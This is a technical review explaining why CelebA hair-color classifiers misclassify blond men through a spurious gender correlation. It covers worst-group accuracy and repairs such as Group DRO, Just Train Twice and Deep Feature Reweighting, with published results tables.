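# Why hair-color classifiers trained on CelebA fail on blond men, and what the benchmark built on that failure measures

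## The hair-color task and the failure on blond men

CelebA is a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes/no labels for attributes such as Eyeglasses, Smiling, Blond_Hair and Male. Researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, and since 2020 one task drawn from it has become a standard test of whether a classifier relies on misleading cues. Researchers train a neural network to predict the Blond_Hair label, then measure its accuracy separately for men and women. Networks trained in the ordinary way are about 95% accurate overall, but they have often classified fewer than half of the blond men correctly.

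The usual explanation is a spurious correlation, in which a property that does not define a label is linked to it in the training data. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female. Hair color is the core feature, the property that defines the label. A network that also relies on gender has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works when the correlation holds and fails when it doesn't, as with blond men. Researchers still use the task, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists CelebA among four widely used benchmarks for spurious correlation.

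### The images and the four groups

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. They took the images from an older face-recognition set, had a professional labeling company annotate them, and split them by person, so that no celebrity appears in both the training and the test images. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that no description of the labeling procedure exists, so how the company decided who counts as blond is unknown. They also found errors in the labels they checked. Liu, Luo and colleagues reported 95% overall accuracy on Blond_Hair for their own network, but did not break that figure down by gender.

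The 2020 work on Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, introduced the division of CelebA images into four groups by their Blond_Hair and Male labels. "Blond men" means the images that carry both labels, whether or not the labels are right. The counts in the table come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), and the accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). The last column is the count multiplied by the accuracy.

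| Group | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy, standard training | Test images wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 | 95.1% | 479 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 | 99.3% | 53 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 | 89.1% | 270 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 | 47.2% | 95 |

Standard training here means empirical risk minimization (ERM). It adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all n training examples,

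(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. Every image counts the same, so the 1,387 blond men carry 0.85% of the weight. Worst-group accuracy is the number that exposes the failure: compute the accuracy within each group and keep the lowest. In the table it is 47.2%.

The failure is common, but that figure depends on how the researchers trained the network. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which should, if anything, favor blond men. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports 41.7% for standard training, and *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) reports 41.1%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi,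 Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports up to 79.7% for standard training, after trying 50 combinations of settings.

### How the average hides it

Weight each group's accuracy by its share of the test set and the overall accuracy is

(0.951 × 9,767 + 0.993 × 7,535 + 0.891 × 2,480 + 0.472 × 180) / 19,962 ≈ 95.5%.

(Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues print 95.6%, which is what the same four accuracies give under the training set's proportions.)

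Blond men make up 0.9% of the test images, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong and everything else right would have an average accuracy of 99.1%. If the network in the table also misclassified the 85 blond men it gets right, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, to 95.1%. Few people would notice that drop in a results table, and someone comparing two networks by average accuracy might well prefer one that misclassifies every blond man.

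Average accuracy also overstates how well the network performs because most people in CelebA are not blond. A program that answers "non-blond" to every image scores 86.7% on the test set, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. The network's average of 95.5% is about nine points higher.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, criticize overall accuracy in general because it is dominated by large groups, which benefit from the spurious correlation. They prefer to average the four group accuracies with equal weight. For the network in the table, this average is 82.7%, which suggests a problem but doesn't show which groups it affects.

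### What gender can tell a classifier

"Women are blond, men are not" is a poor description of the shortcut, because that rule would do badly on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond and 2.0% of the men. Since most women are not blond either, a classifier given only the gender label would do best by answering "non-blond" for everybody, which would be right 85.1% of the time. Calling all the women blond and all the men non-blond would be right 55.1% of the time.

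Waterbirds, the other image dataset that papers in this field nearly always use, consists of photographs of land birds and water birds that researchers pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Chakraborty and colleagues note that 95% of the training images pair the bird with its matching background, so a network could do very well in training by looking only at the background. CelebA has no comparable cue that would let a network do that well while ignoring the hair.

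The correlation in CelebA is also one-sided, because the men are almost always non-blond while the women's hair color is less predictable. Women appear in 94% of the images labeled blond, a figure that *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) also gives. The non-blond images are split almost evenly, with 51.7% showing women and 48.3% showing men.

Gender becomes useful once the hair itself is ambiguous. The odds of being blond are 22,880 to 71,629 for a woman, or about 0.32, and 1,387 to 66,874 for a man, or about 0.021. The odds for women are about 15 times higher. Bayes' rule combines these starting odds with the evidence from the hair:

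odds of blond = starting odds for that gender × likelihood ratio of the hair,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often hair that looks like this turns up on blond people than on non-blond people. Assume, to keep things simple, that this ratio does not depend on gender. A classifier built for the highest average accuracy should answer "blond" whenever the product is above 1. For a woman, that takes a likelihood ratio of about 3. For a man it takes about 48.

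If some darkish blond hair has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds that it is labeled blond are 3.2 on a woman (a 76% chance) and 0.21 on a man (a 17% chance). To maximize average accuracy, a classifier should therefore answer "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man, even though their hair is the same. A classifier with no access to gender would start from the overall odds of 0.175, reach odds of 1.75, and answer "blond" for both.

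The accuracies in the table differ in the direction this calculation predicts, in both classes. The network misses blond men far more often than blond women, and it wrongly labels 4.9% of non-blond women as blond, compared with 0.7% of non-blond men. Lowering the blond score for men reduces accuracy on the 180 test images of blond men but improves it on the 7,535 of non-blond men.

The calculation explains the direction of the failure better than its size. An ideal classifier would misclassify more than half of the blond men this way only if the hair in more than half of their photographs provided less than 48-to-1 evidence of being blond. That may be the case, or the network may lower its estimate for men by more than the odds justify. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the counts.

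### Whether gender is really the cue

This shows that using gender would help a network classify hair color, but not that the network does use it. A network could also score low on blond men if 1,387 examples were too few to learn from, if men's hair were harder to see, or if it relied on some other property that men tend to share.

Delzer and Bender call gender arguably the most complex of the misleading cues in their five datasets, because a network has to assemble it from simpler ones: beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup. They expected this to make gender harder to exploit. But a network may not need to combine cues, since any single attribute found almost only in men could count as evidence against blond hair. In the *SwordBench* (2026) table of how CelebA's attributes overlap, more than 99.7% of the people with mustaches, sideburns or neckties also carry the Male label.

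Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, tested the question more directly, by altering the images. Their method needs an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They compress a face, then shift the numbers in the direction that lowers the hair classifier's "blond" score fastest, and keep going until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The rebuilt picture is a counterfactual: roughly the same face, minus whatever made the classifier answer "blond". They then run a second classifier, trained to predict the Male label, on the picture before and after, and compute

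relative change = change in the "male" score / change in the "blond" score.

A value near 0 means the two classifiers respond to different things in the image. A value of −1 would mean that removing blondness adds exactly as much maleness.

The average relative change was −0.052 for a hair classifier with standard training and +0.025 for one trained with Group DRO. Cohen and colleagues also measured accuracy on images that go against the correlation, blond men and non-blond women. They used the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random blond image above a random non-blond one, and it rose from 0.91 to 0.95. They repeated the comparison with FLAC, a method that penalizes a network for encoding gender. The relative change went from −0.081 to −0.039, and the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.93.

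The signs are what we would expect if the classifier used gender, but the effects are small. A value of −0.052 means that when the "blond" score falls by 0.6, the "male" score rises by about 0.03. The same test on Waterbirds gave 0.35 for the water background, about seven times as much. An AUC of 0.91 on the hardest pairing means that even the baseline ranked a blond man above a non-blond woman about nine times out of ten. Hair color evidently drives most of the score. This fits a network that lowers the "blond" score for men when hair color is unclear, since those are the only cases where gender could help it.

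These numbers have at least two problems. Cohen and colleagues describe their 1,024 test images as balanced over the four groups, which would require 256 blond men, but the standard test set has only 180, so either some images were repeated or the groups were not exactly balanced. More seriously, the method only lowers the "blond" score. If the network already scores a blond man below 0.5, his score cannot fall by 0.6, so scores have the least room to fall on the images where the classifier fails.

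The "male" classifier may also rely on a shortcut, a risk that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge for their method in general. If it uses blond hair as a sign of a woman, darkening the hair will raise the "male" score even when the face has not changed. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, in *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020), audited a gender classifier trained on CelebA and found that adding blond hair to a man's picture was decisive in confusing it. When they removed all blond women from the training data and tried again, the "male" score collapsed even without blond hair. The −0.052 is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The gap between −0.052 and +0.025 is better evidence, provided the same "male" classifier scored both sets of pictures, since a flaw in that classifier should affect both.

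Chakraborty and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the picture matter by drawing heatmaps of how much each pixel counts for or against the classifier's answer. In their example of a blond man, the face counts against "blond", and they interpret this as a sign that the classifier is using the shortcut. The heatmaps are a good illustration, but they cover only one picture per group.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues tested whether the region a standard network relies on most is the part of the image that defines the label. They cut each image into that region and the remainder, spliced together regions from images with opposite labels, and retrained the network's last layer on the composites. They did this twice, once treating the relied-on region as the part that defines the label and once treating the remainder that way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the validation set was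 88.4% with the relied-on region and 22.6% with the remainder, so the network had been relying mainly on the bird. On CelebA the figures were 84.6% and 83.9%, too close to show whether the network had been relying mainly on the hair. They attribute this to the network's attention covering only part of the hair, which leaves some hair on both sides of the cut.

They also raise the possibility that the misleading cue may be in the hair, which would be the most serious challenge to the gender explanation. Across CelebA, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the rest. Only 0.55% of blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8.2% of the rest. Neither cue seems able to explain the failure by itself. Wavy hair raises the odds of being blond by a factor of about 2, whereas gender changes them by a factor of 15. Being bald or wearing a hat lowers the odds by a factor of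 16, but this applies to only 7% of the images and just 166 blond people of either sex. A bald head or a hat is also a fairly good reason not to answer "blond".

Hair length is a stronger candidate. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues observed, by eye, that short hair in CelebA tends to be non-blond. Short hair also gives a network fewer pixels to judge color from, so it could hurt accuracy on men even without a shortcut. But CelebA has no label for hair length, so nobody can use its labels to repeat the odds calculation for length or to check whether the network does better on long-haired blond men than on short-haired blond women. A network could score 47.2% because it is less likely to predict blond for male faces or because it is less likely to do so for short hair.

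## The 2020 Group DRO experiments

A researcher who knows which training images show blond men can give errors on those images more weight, whether the network misclassifies these men because of their faces or their short hair. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built a training method called Group DRO on this idea in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020 and made the blond-hair task a benchmark. At first the method made no difference on CelebA. It worked only once they stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly, and much of the later debate about why classifiers fail on blond men starts from that result.

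### The objective and the algorithm

Group DRO takes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest of the four:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and the sum runs over the images in that group. Whenever blond men have the highest average loss, they are the only group that counts. The method needs group labels for the training images but not for the test images, so the finished network sees only the photograph.

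The obvious way to minimize a maximum is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. An earlier algorithm did this, and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight and shift the weights gradually. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, with equal chances, and draw a training image from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss on that image).
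3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's parameters, scaled by the group's new weight.

In practice, the experiments use batches of 128 images, which can update the weights of several groups at once. Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, the step size is 1, and the losses are 0.1 for non-blond women, 0.02 for non-blond men, 0.3 for blond women and 1.5 for blond men. The multipliers are 1.11, 1.02, 1.35 and 4.48, and sum to 7.96. The weight of blond men rises to 4.48/7.96, or about 0.56, and a second update with the same losses would raise it to 0.83. Standard training in effect gives them a weight of 0.0085, their share of the images. Once the loss on blond men falls below that of another group, weight starts to shift to that group.

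The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters. The loss isn't convex for neural networks, so the case for using the algorithm on them rests on experiments.

### Results on CelebA

The experiments started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network with more than 20 million parameters, and trained it in three ways. The first was 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with the usual L2 penalty, which adds λ × the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, with λ = 0.0001. The second raised λ to 0.1, which penalized large parameters much more heavily. The third, early stopping, kept the usual penalty but ended training after one epoch.

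| Regime | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Standard | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| To convergence | Group DRO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Standard | 95.7% | 40.4% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 95.0% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Standard | 91.3% | 14.2% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
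| Early stopping | Group DRO | 87.5% | 85.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Neither change works alone. Group DRO without strong regularization gets 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training, and the strong penalty without Group DRO gets 37.8%. Together they reach 86.7%, and average accuracy falls by 2.3 points compared with standard training under the same penalty. (After one epoch the test accuracies are higher than the training ones, probably because the training figures include predictions from early in the epoch.)

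Even with the strong penalty, small groups can lose more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 1, this adds 0.027 for blond men and 0.004 for non-blond women, so training continues to prioritize blond men after their loss has fallen to the level of the other groups. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference equal to two of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set.

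A simpler method is to upweight the small groups by a fixed amount, in this case by sampling all four groups equally often. After a wider search over settings, standard training reached 47.8% on the worst group, upweighting 83.3% and Group DRO 88.9%. Upweighting thus achieves most of the gain. The remaining gap amounts to ten photographs, and the reported standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points reflect only the size of the test group, not the variation between training runs. CelebA therefore gives only weak evidence that Group DRO beats upweighting. The better evidence comes from MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where standard training scored 66.4% on the worst group, upweighting 64.8% and Group DRO 77.7%.

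They also tested Group DRO with the wrong groups, replacing the Male label with Wearing_Lipstick and adding four attributes that should be irrelevant, such as Eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. With the strong penalty, it still got 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, so a rough stand-in for gender is enough for most of the improvement. The result doesn't show which cue the network had been using, since wearing lipstick probably correlates with long hair as well as with being female.

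### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

Group DRO adjusts the group weights using only training losses. If the network fits every training image, even the largest group loss is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to correct. If all four group losses are 0.001, for example, every weight is multiplied by the same factor, so the relative weights don't change, and the gradients are also close to zero. The network is already nearly optimal for both average and worst-group training loss, so switching between those objectives changes little. The failure appears only on new images, where accuracy falls from 100% to 41.1% for blond men and from 100% to 94.7% on average.

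Under the strong penalty, the network can't fit every training image, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With standard training, many of the errors are on blond men, of whom the network classifies 40.4% correctly in training and 37.8% in testing. With group DRO, those figures are 93.4% and 86.7%. For both methods, training accuracy is now a reasonable guide to test accuracy, so improving the first improves the second.

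The two standard networks with test scores of 41.1% and 37.8% fail for different reasons. The regularized one also misclassifies most blond men in its training set. The odds calculation in the previous section would lead us to expect such errors, because answering "non-blond" for a man with unclear hair is usually right. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the test data resemble the training data. But the network that trained to convergence got at least 99.9% of the blond men in its training set right, so we need some account of memorization to explain why it still fails on new ones.

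### A toy model of memorization

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, offer an explanation using a model simple enough to analyze. Every example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, each equal to +1 or −1, and the two agree in most examples. The classifier's inputs are one core feature (y plus random noise), one spurious feature (a plus much less noise) and N further features that are pure noise. It computes a weighted sum of these features, and the sign of the sum is its prediction.

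The noise features make memorization possible. In a photograph, the equivalent might be an odd shadow that occurs in only one picture. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights changes its output on that example and almost no others. The classifier can correct its error on any training example this way without learning anything that helps on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues count an example as memorized when the multiple of its noise vector exceeds a fixed threshold.

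Many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly. Among those that get every example right by a fixed margin, gradient descent on the usual loss tends toward the set with the smallest sum of squares. Each memorized example adds to that sum, so the solution tends to memorize few examples.

If the noise in the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, that feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. A classifier that relies on it must therefore memorize about 160 of 1,000 training examples. If a and y disagree in 100 of those examples and the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only those 100 exceptions. But it gets every new exception wrong, because it has memorized only the ones in the training set.

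The paper's theorem covers a more extreme case, in which at most about one example in 2,000 is an exception. A classifier trained with upweighting can keep its error on the worst group below a quarter when there are no noise features, but the error is at least two thirds when there are enough of them. Upweighting doesn't help when there are many noise features because the model weights with the smallest norm that fit every training example are the same however much each example counts.

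CelebA matches this model only loosely. The pairing "women blond, men not" holds for just 55.1% of the training images, and in a simulation with an even split, a larger model no longer did worse on the worst group. I think a narrower version of the argument still holds, in which the network uses hair color where it is clear, uses gender where it isn't, and memorizes the blond men it would otherwise misclassify. That would fit the group counts, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

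### Model size

The same paper tested the idea on CelebA by using upweighting to train ResNet-10 networks of increasing width. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. As the networks got wider, training error went to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though average test error fell.

With standard training, worst-group error was above 50% at every width, so extra parameters remove the benefit of upweighting but don't cause the original failure. The early-stopping results above support this. After one epoch, the standard network classified only 14.2% of its worst training group correctly, so it had hardly memorized the blond men, and its worst-group test accuracy was still only 25.0%.

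Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also tried discarding images until every group was as small as the group of blond men, which leaves 3.4% of the training set. A wide network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best one trained with upweighting, and about the same average error. The toy model may explain the improvement. If the 900 ordinary examples in the illustration are cut to 100, a model that uses the core feature has to memorize about 32 examples, while one that uses the shortcut still has to memorize 100.

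### Gradient starvation and large margins

The toy model assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. That assumption is debatable for CelebA, where hair color is supposed to define the label. There are two other proposed explanations for why training would favor a shortcut even over a core feature that predicts the label perfectly.

The first is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed it for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. Write the margin m for the network's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so that m is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the strength of its pull on the network is

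1 / (1 + exp(m)).

With logistic loss, an image's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 0.5 at a margin of 0 and by 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once a quickly learned feature has brought an image to a margin of 5, the image therefore contributes about 1/75 as much to learning other features as it did at a margin of 0. The network may then never learn a slower feature, however useful it would have been. Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for two coupled features in a simplified network, where strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

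Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the L2 penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the squared outputs, which limits the network's confidence. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% over ten runs, without group labels in the training loss, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The version they used on CelebA pulls the outputs toward a target value, and they tuned the target and the strength of the penalty separately for blond and non-blond images. Even if it did not reduce starvation, such a penalty could raise accuracy on blond men by making the network more likely to predict "blond".

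Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, instead attribute shortcut learning to the pull toward large margins. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the margins even after the model classifies every training example correctly. In a linear model, this leads toward the solution that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest weights. Suppose the core feature always equals the label y, and the shortcut agrees with y 90% of the time but is ten times as large. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core feature, but only 0.1 on the shortcut when it agrees with y. The classifier can then use noise to fit the examples where the shortcut disagrees.

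One such model, trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features, got every training example right but only about 30% of new exceptions. It had fewer parameters than examples, so overparameterization can't be the whole explanation. The margin account can't fully explain the failure either, at least for CelebA, because large margins build up over long training and accuracy on blond men was already low after one epoch.

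Puli and colleagues tested four losses that discourage margins from growing too large. When they chose settings using group labels on the validation set, these losses scored between 79.4% and 82.8% on the worst group in CelebA, compared with 72.8% for standard training. But they ran only two seeds, and the standard-training figure has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The comparison is more convincing when they chose settings without group labels, where the four losses scored between 70.3% and 76.7% and standard training scored 57.5%. They also found that standard training's score varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay (the L2 penalty). In its best run, the loss was similar across groups, which they take to mean that those settings had kept the margins from growing too large.

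One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, so its success on CelebA doesn't show which account is right. Puli and colleagues argue for their account by noting that spectral decoupling also works in their linear example, where an assumption behind the starvation proof fails. This is a fair objection to the proof, but not to the broader idea that the network stops learning from examples it already classifies confidently. Their account also has a weakness, because it assumes that hair color predicts the label perfectly, and Wu and colleagues found errors in the CelebA labels they checked.

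### Later tests

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) returned to memorization as the central explanation. They trained a linear classifier on data with a shortcut that was easier to learn than the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without noise features, the classifier used the shortcut first and then moved to the core feature, because the exceptions, where the shortcut disagreed with the label, still produced large losses. With noise features, it memorized the exceptions and kept using the shortcut. On this view, starvation is temporary unless the network can fit the exceptions without the core feature.

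Their remedy gives a training image more weight when networks that were not trained on it misclassify it. Memorization can't improve those networks' predictions for that image. The method reached 90.5% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 88.3% for Group DRO in the same table, and needed no group labels for the training images. We would expect this result if memorization is the obstacle. But the method also gives blond men more weight in training, which helps under nearly any explanation of the failure.

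Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, tested the margin account more directly. They analyzed linear networks trained on clustered data with squared error, a loss that penalizes outputs for overshooting the label and so has no pull toward ever larger margins. In the simplest case, the trained network's weight on the direction of a cluster is

p × d / (s² + p × d²),

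where p is the cluster's share of the data, d its distance from the origin and s² the variance within clusters. With d and s² both 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one holding 5% gets 0.05. If s² is close to zero, both weights are close to 1. Large clusters therefore dominate because examples vary within clusters, even with no reward for large margins. Lim and colleagues conclude that the pull toward large margins is not the only major cause of shortcuts. Their evidence from CelebA is slighter. In a small network, heatmaps of the fastest-learned features highlight the edges of the face or the background more than the hair, which suggests that the network learns something other than hair color first but does not identify it as gender.

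Two papers from 2025 looked for memorization inside trained networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three of a network's channels, chosen for their large weights or gradients. On Waterbirds, training accuracy shifted by as much as 12 points in the small groups and by at most 2.2 points in the large ones, and they report that CelebA's smallest group behaves similarly. I don't find this very persuasive evidence of memorization. The Waterbirds network classified only 48% and 70% of the two small groups correctly in training, so it had not memorized much of them. A group with accuracy near 50% also probably has many images close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can flip the answer.

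*FairDropout* (2025) instead looked for the neurons that matter most to individual examples. Dropping those tied to an example from a small group lowered worst-group training accuracy less than dropping those tied to examples from other groups, and in about 75% of cases it improved worst-group accuracy on the test set. This is closer to the toy model, in which each memorized exception has its own direction in the weights and removing it does almost no harm to the other examples.

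## Two repairs that need fewer gender labels

Group DRO needs a gender label for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images. CelebA has these labels, but most datasets lack labels for the misleading cue a network relies on, and adding them is expensive. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) use gender labels only for the 19,867 validation images. Both raise worst-group accuracy above 80%, and how they do it is also evidence of what goes wrong in standard training.

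### Just Train Twice

A network that trains only briefly has no time to memorize the blond men in its training set, so it gets most of them wrong. Liu and colleagues use those errors as a substitute for gender labels. JTT has two stages:

1. Train a network in the standard way for T epochs, then collect every training image that it misclassifies. These images form the error set E.
2. Train a second network on all the images, with λ copies of each image in E.

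The second network therefore minimizes

λ × (sum of losses over images in E) + (sum of losses over all other images).

Setting λ = 1 gives standard training. If T is too large, the first network fits every image and E is empty. The best settings on CelebA were T = 1 epoch and λ = 50.

Compared with standard training, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. On the test set, it classifies at least 61 more blond men correctly and makes about 1,500 more errors overall. Group DRO does better than JTT on both measures, with 88.9% worst-group accuracy and 92.9% average accuracy.

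### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues then used the gender labels to see which images the first network had misclassified. The error set contains 94.7% of the blond men in the training data, or about 1,313 of 1,387, but they make up only 9.4% of it. It must therefore hold about 1,313 / 0.094 ≈ 14,000 images. Blond women are 5.42 times as common in the error set as in the training data, where they account for 14.1% of the images, so they make up about 5.42 × 14.1% ≈ 76% of it. That is roughly 10,600 images, or nearly half of all the blond women. (The size of the set and the share of blond women are calculations from rounded published figures, so they are approximate.)

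After one epoch, the first network was missing blond hair on both sexes, but most often on men. Blond people make up about 86% of the error set. With 50 copies of each error, the second network's training data is about 72% blond, up from 15% originally. The ratio of blond women to blond men also falls, from 16:1 to about 8:1. So on CelebA the method largely upweights the blond class, with some extra weight for the men in it. This would explain the drop in average accuracy, since a network trained on mostly blond people will tend to predict "blond" too often.

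Liu and colleagues noticed that blond women were overrepresented even though they fit the correlation, and suggested that this was because the blond label is rare. Some of their other experiments support this. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell substantially when they removed the images that fit the correlation from the error set, and it also fell when they removed the images that go against the correlation. They did not retune λ in either case, which may explain part of both drops.

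They also used the true gender labels to upweight only the two groups that go against the correlation, blond men and non-blond women. Accuracy on the worst group was only 57.2%. But non-blond women make up 98% of the images in those two groups, so upweighting both groups makes the blond class even rarer. The result suggests that working against the gender correlation achieves little if it worsens the class imbalance. It doesn't show how well JTT would do if its error set held only blond men.

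An error set with a higher share of blond men isn't necessarily better, either. Liu and colleagues compared JTT with CVaR DRO, which repeatedly finds the training images with the highest loss and trains on those. Its best setting on CelebA used the top 0.85% of images by loss, about 1,387 at a time. Around 13% of these were blond men, a slightly higher share than in JTT's error set, but the images included only 13% of all the blond men in the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 64.4%.

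### Tuning with and without gender labels

JTT never uses gender labels to train either network, but Liu and colleagues used gender labels on the validation set to choose T, λ, the learning rate and the L2 penalty by worst-group accuracy. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT scored 40.6% on the worst group, below the 47.2% for standard training tuned with gender labels. They report that tuning for average accuracy generally favors weaker penalties and longer training, the conditions under which Group DRO also failed.

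Tuning can require few gender labels. JTT still reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 images. A sample of that size contains about nine blond men, so each one changes the measured accuracy for that group by about 11 points. That is too few to reliably distinguish two similar settings, but apparently enough to rule out bad ones. This approach still requires knowing that gender is the cue to label.

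### Deep Feature Reweighting

JTT trains two whole networks, while DFR, introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trains one in the standard way and then replaces only its last layer. A ResNet-50 turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them to decide between "blond" and "non-blond". DFR replaces the weights in that sum and keeps the features.

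To fit new weights, they take all 182 blond men in the validation set and draw 182 images at random from each of the other groups, which makes 728 images at most. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, then fit a logistic regression by minimizing

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + α × Σ |wⱼ|,

where zᵢ is the list of features for image i, yᵢ is +1 for blond and −1 for non-blond, w and b are the new weights and offset, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 2,048 weights and only 728 images, the regression could otherwise fit the images perfectly using irrelevant features. This penalty, called L1, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights. The penalty's strength is the only setting they tune, and for that they fit on one half of the validation set and test on the other.

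Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Both the penalty and the averaging help, since DFR scored 86.0% without the penalty and about 85% with a single draw. The comparison with JTT slightly favors DFR, because DFR fits weights to the validation images while JTT uses them only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them to improve the model as well as tune it.

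A later method combines the two ideas. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training data and refit its last layer on the other 20%, giving each image a weight proportional to

(1/n_y) × exp(−γ × p),

where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label, n_y is the number of images in that hair class, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 34 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.9. Like the method of Bayat and colleagues, this uses errors on images that the network has not trained on, so there is no need to stop it early as in JTT. The factor 1/n_y balances the hair classes explicitly, where JTT's error set did so as a side effect. Qiu and colleagues still use gender labels for tuning.

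### What the features contain

DFR retrains only the last layer of the network. If new weights on the same features classify most blond men correctly, the features must already have contained information about hair color that works for men. On this reading, standard training learned adequate features for hair color but weighted them badly. The toy model of memorization in the previous section could not have shown this, because its features were given in advance.

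An alternative is that the 728 balanced images did most of the work, and that almost any features would have served. Kirichenko and colleagues ran several variations that bear on this:

| Training of the features | Images for the new last layer | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then CelebA | Balanced validation images | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then CelebA | Balanced training images | 80.7% |
| ImageNet, then CelebA without blond men | Balanced training images | 89.0% |
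| CelebA only | Balanced validation images | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | Balanced validation images | 73.1% |

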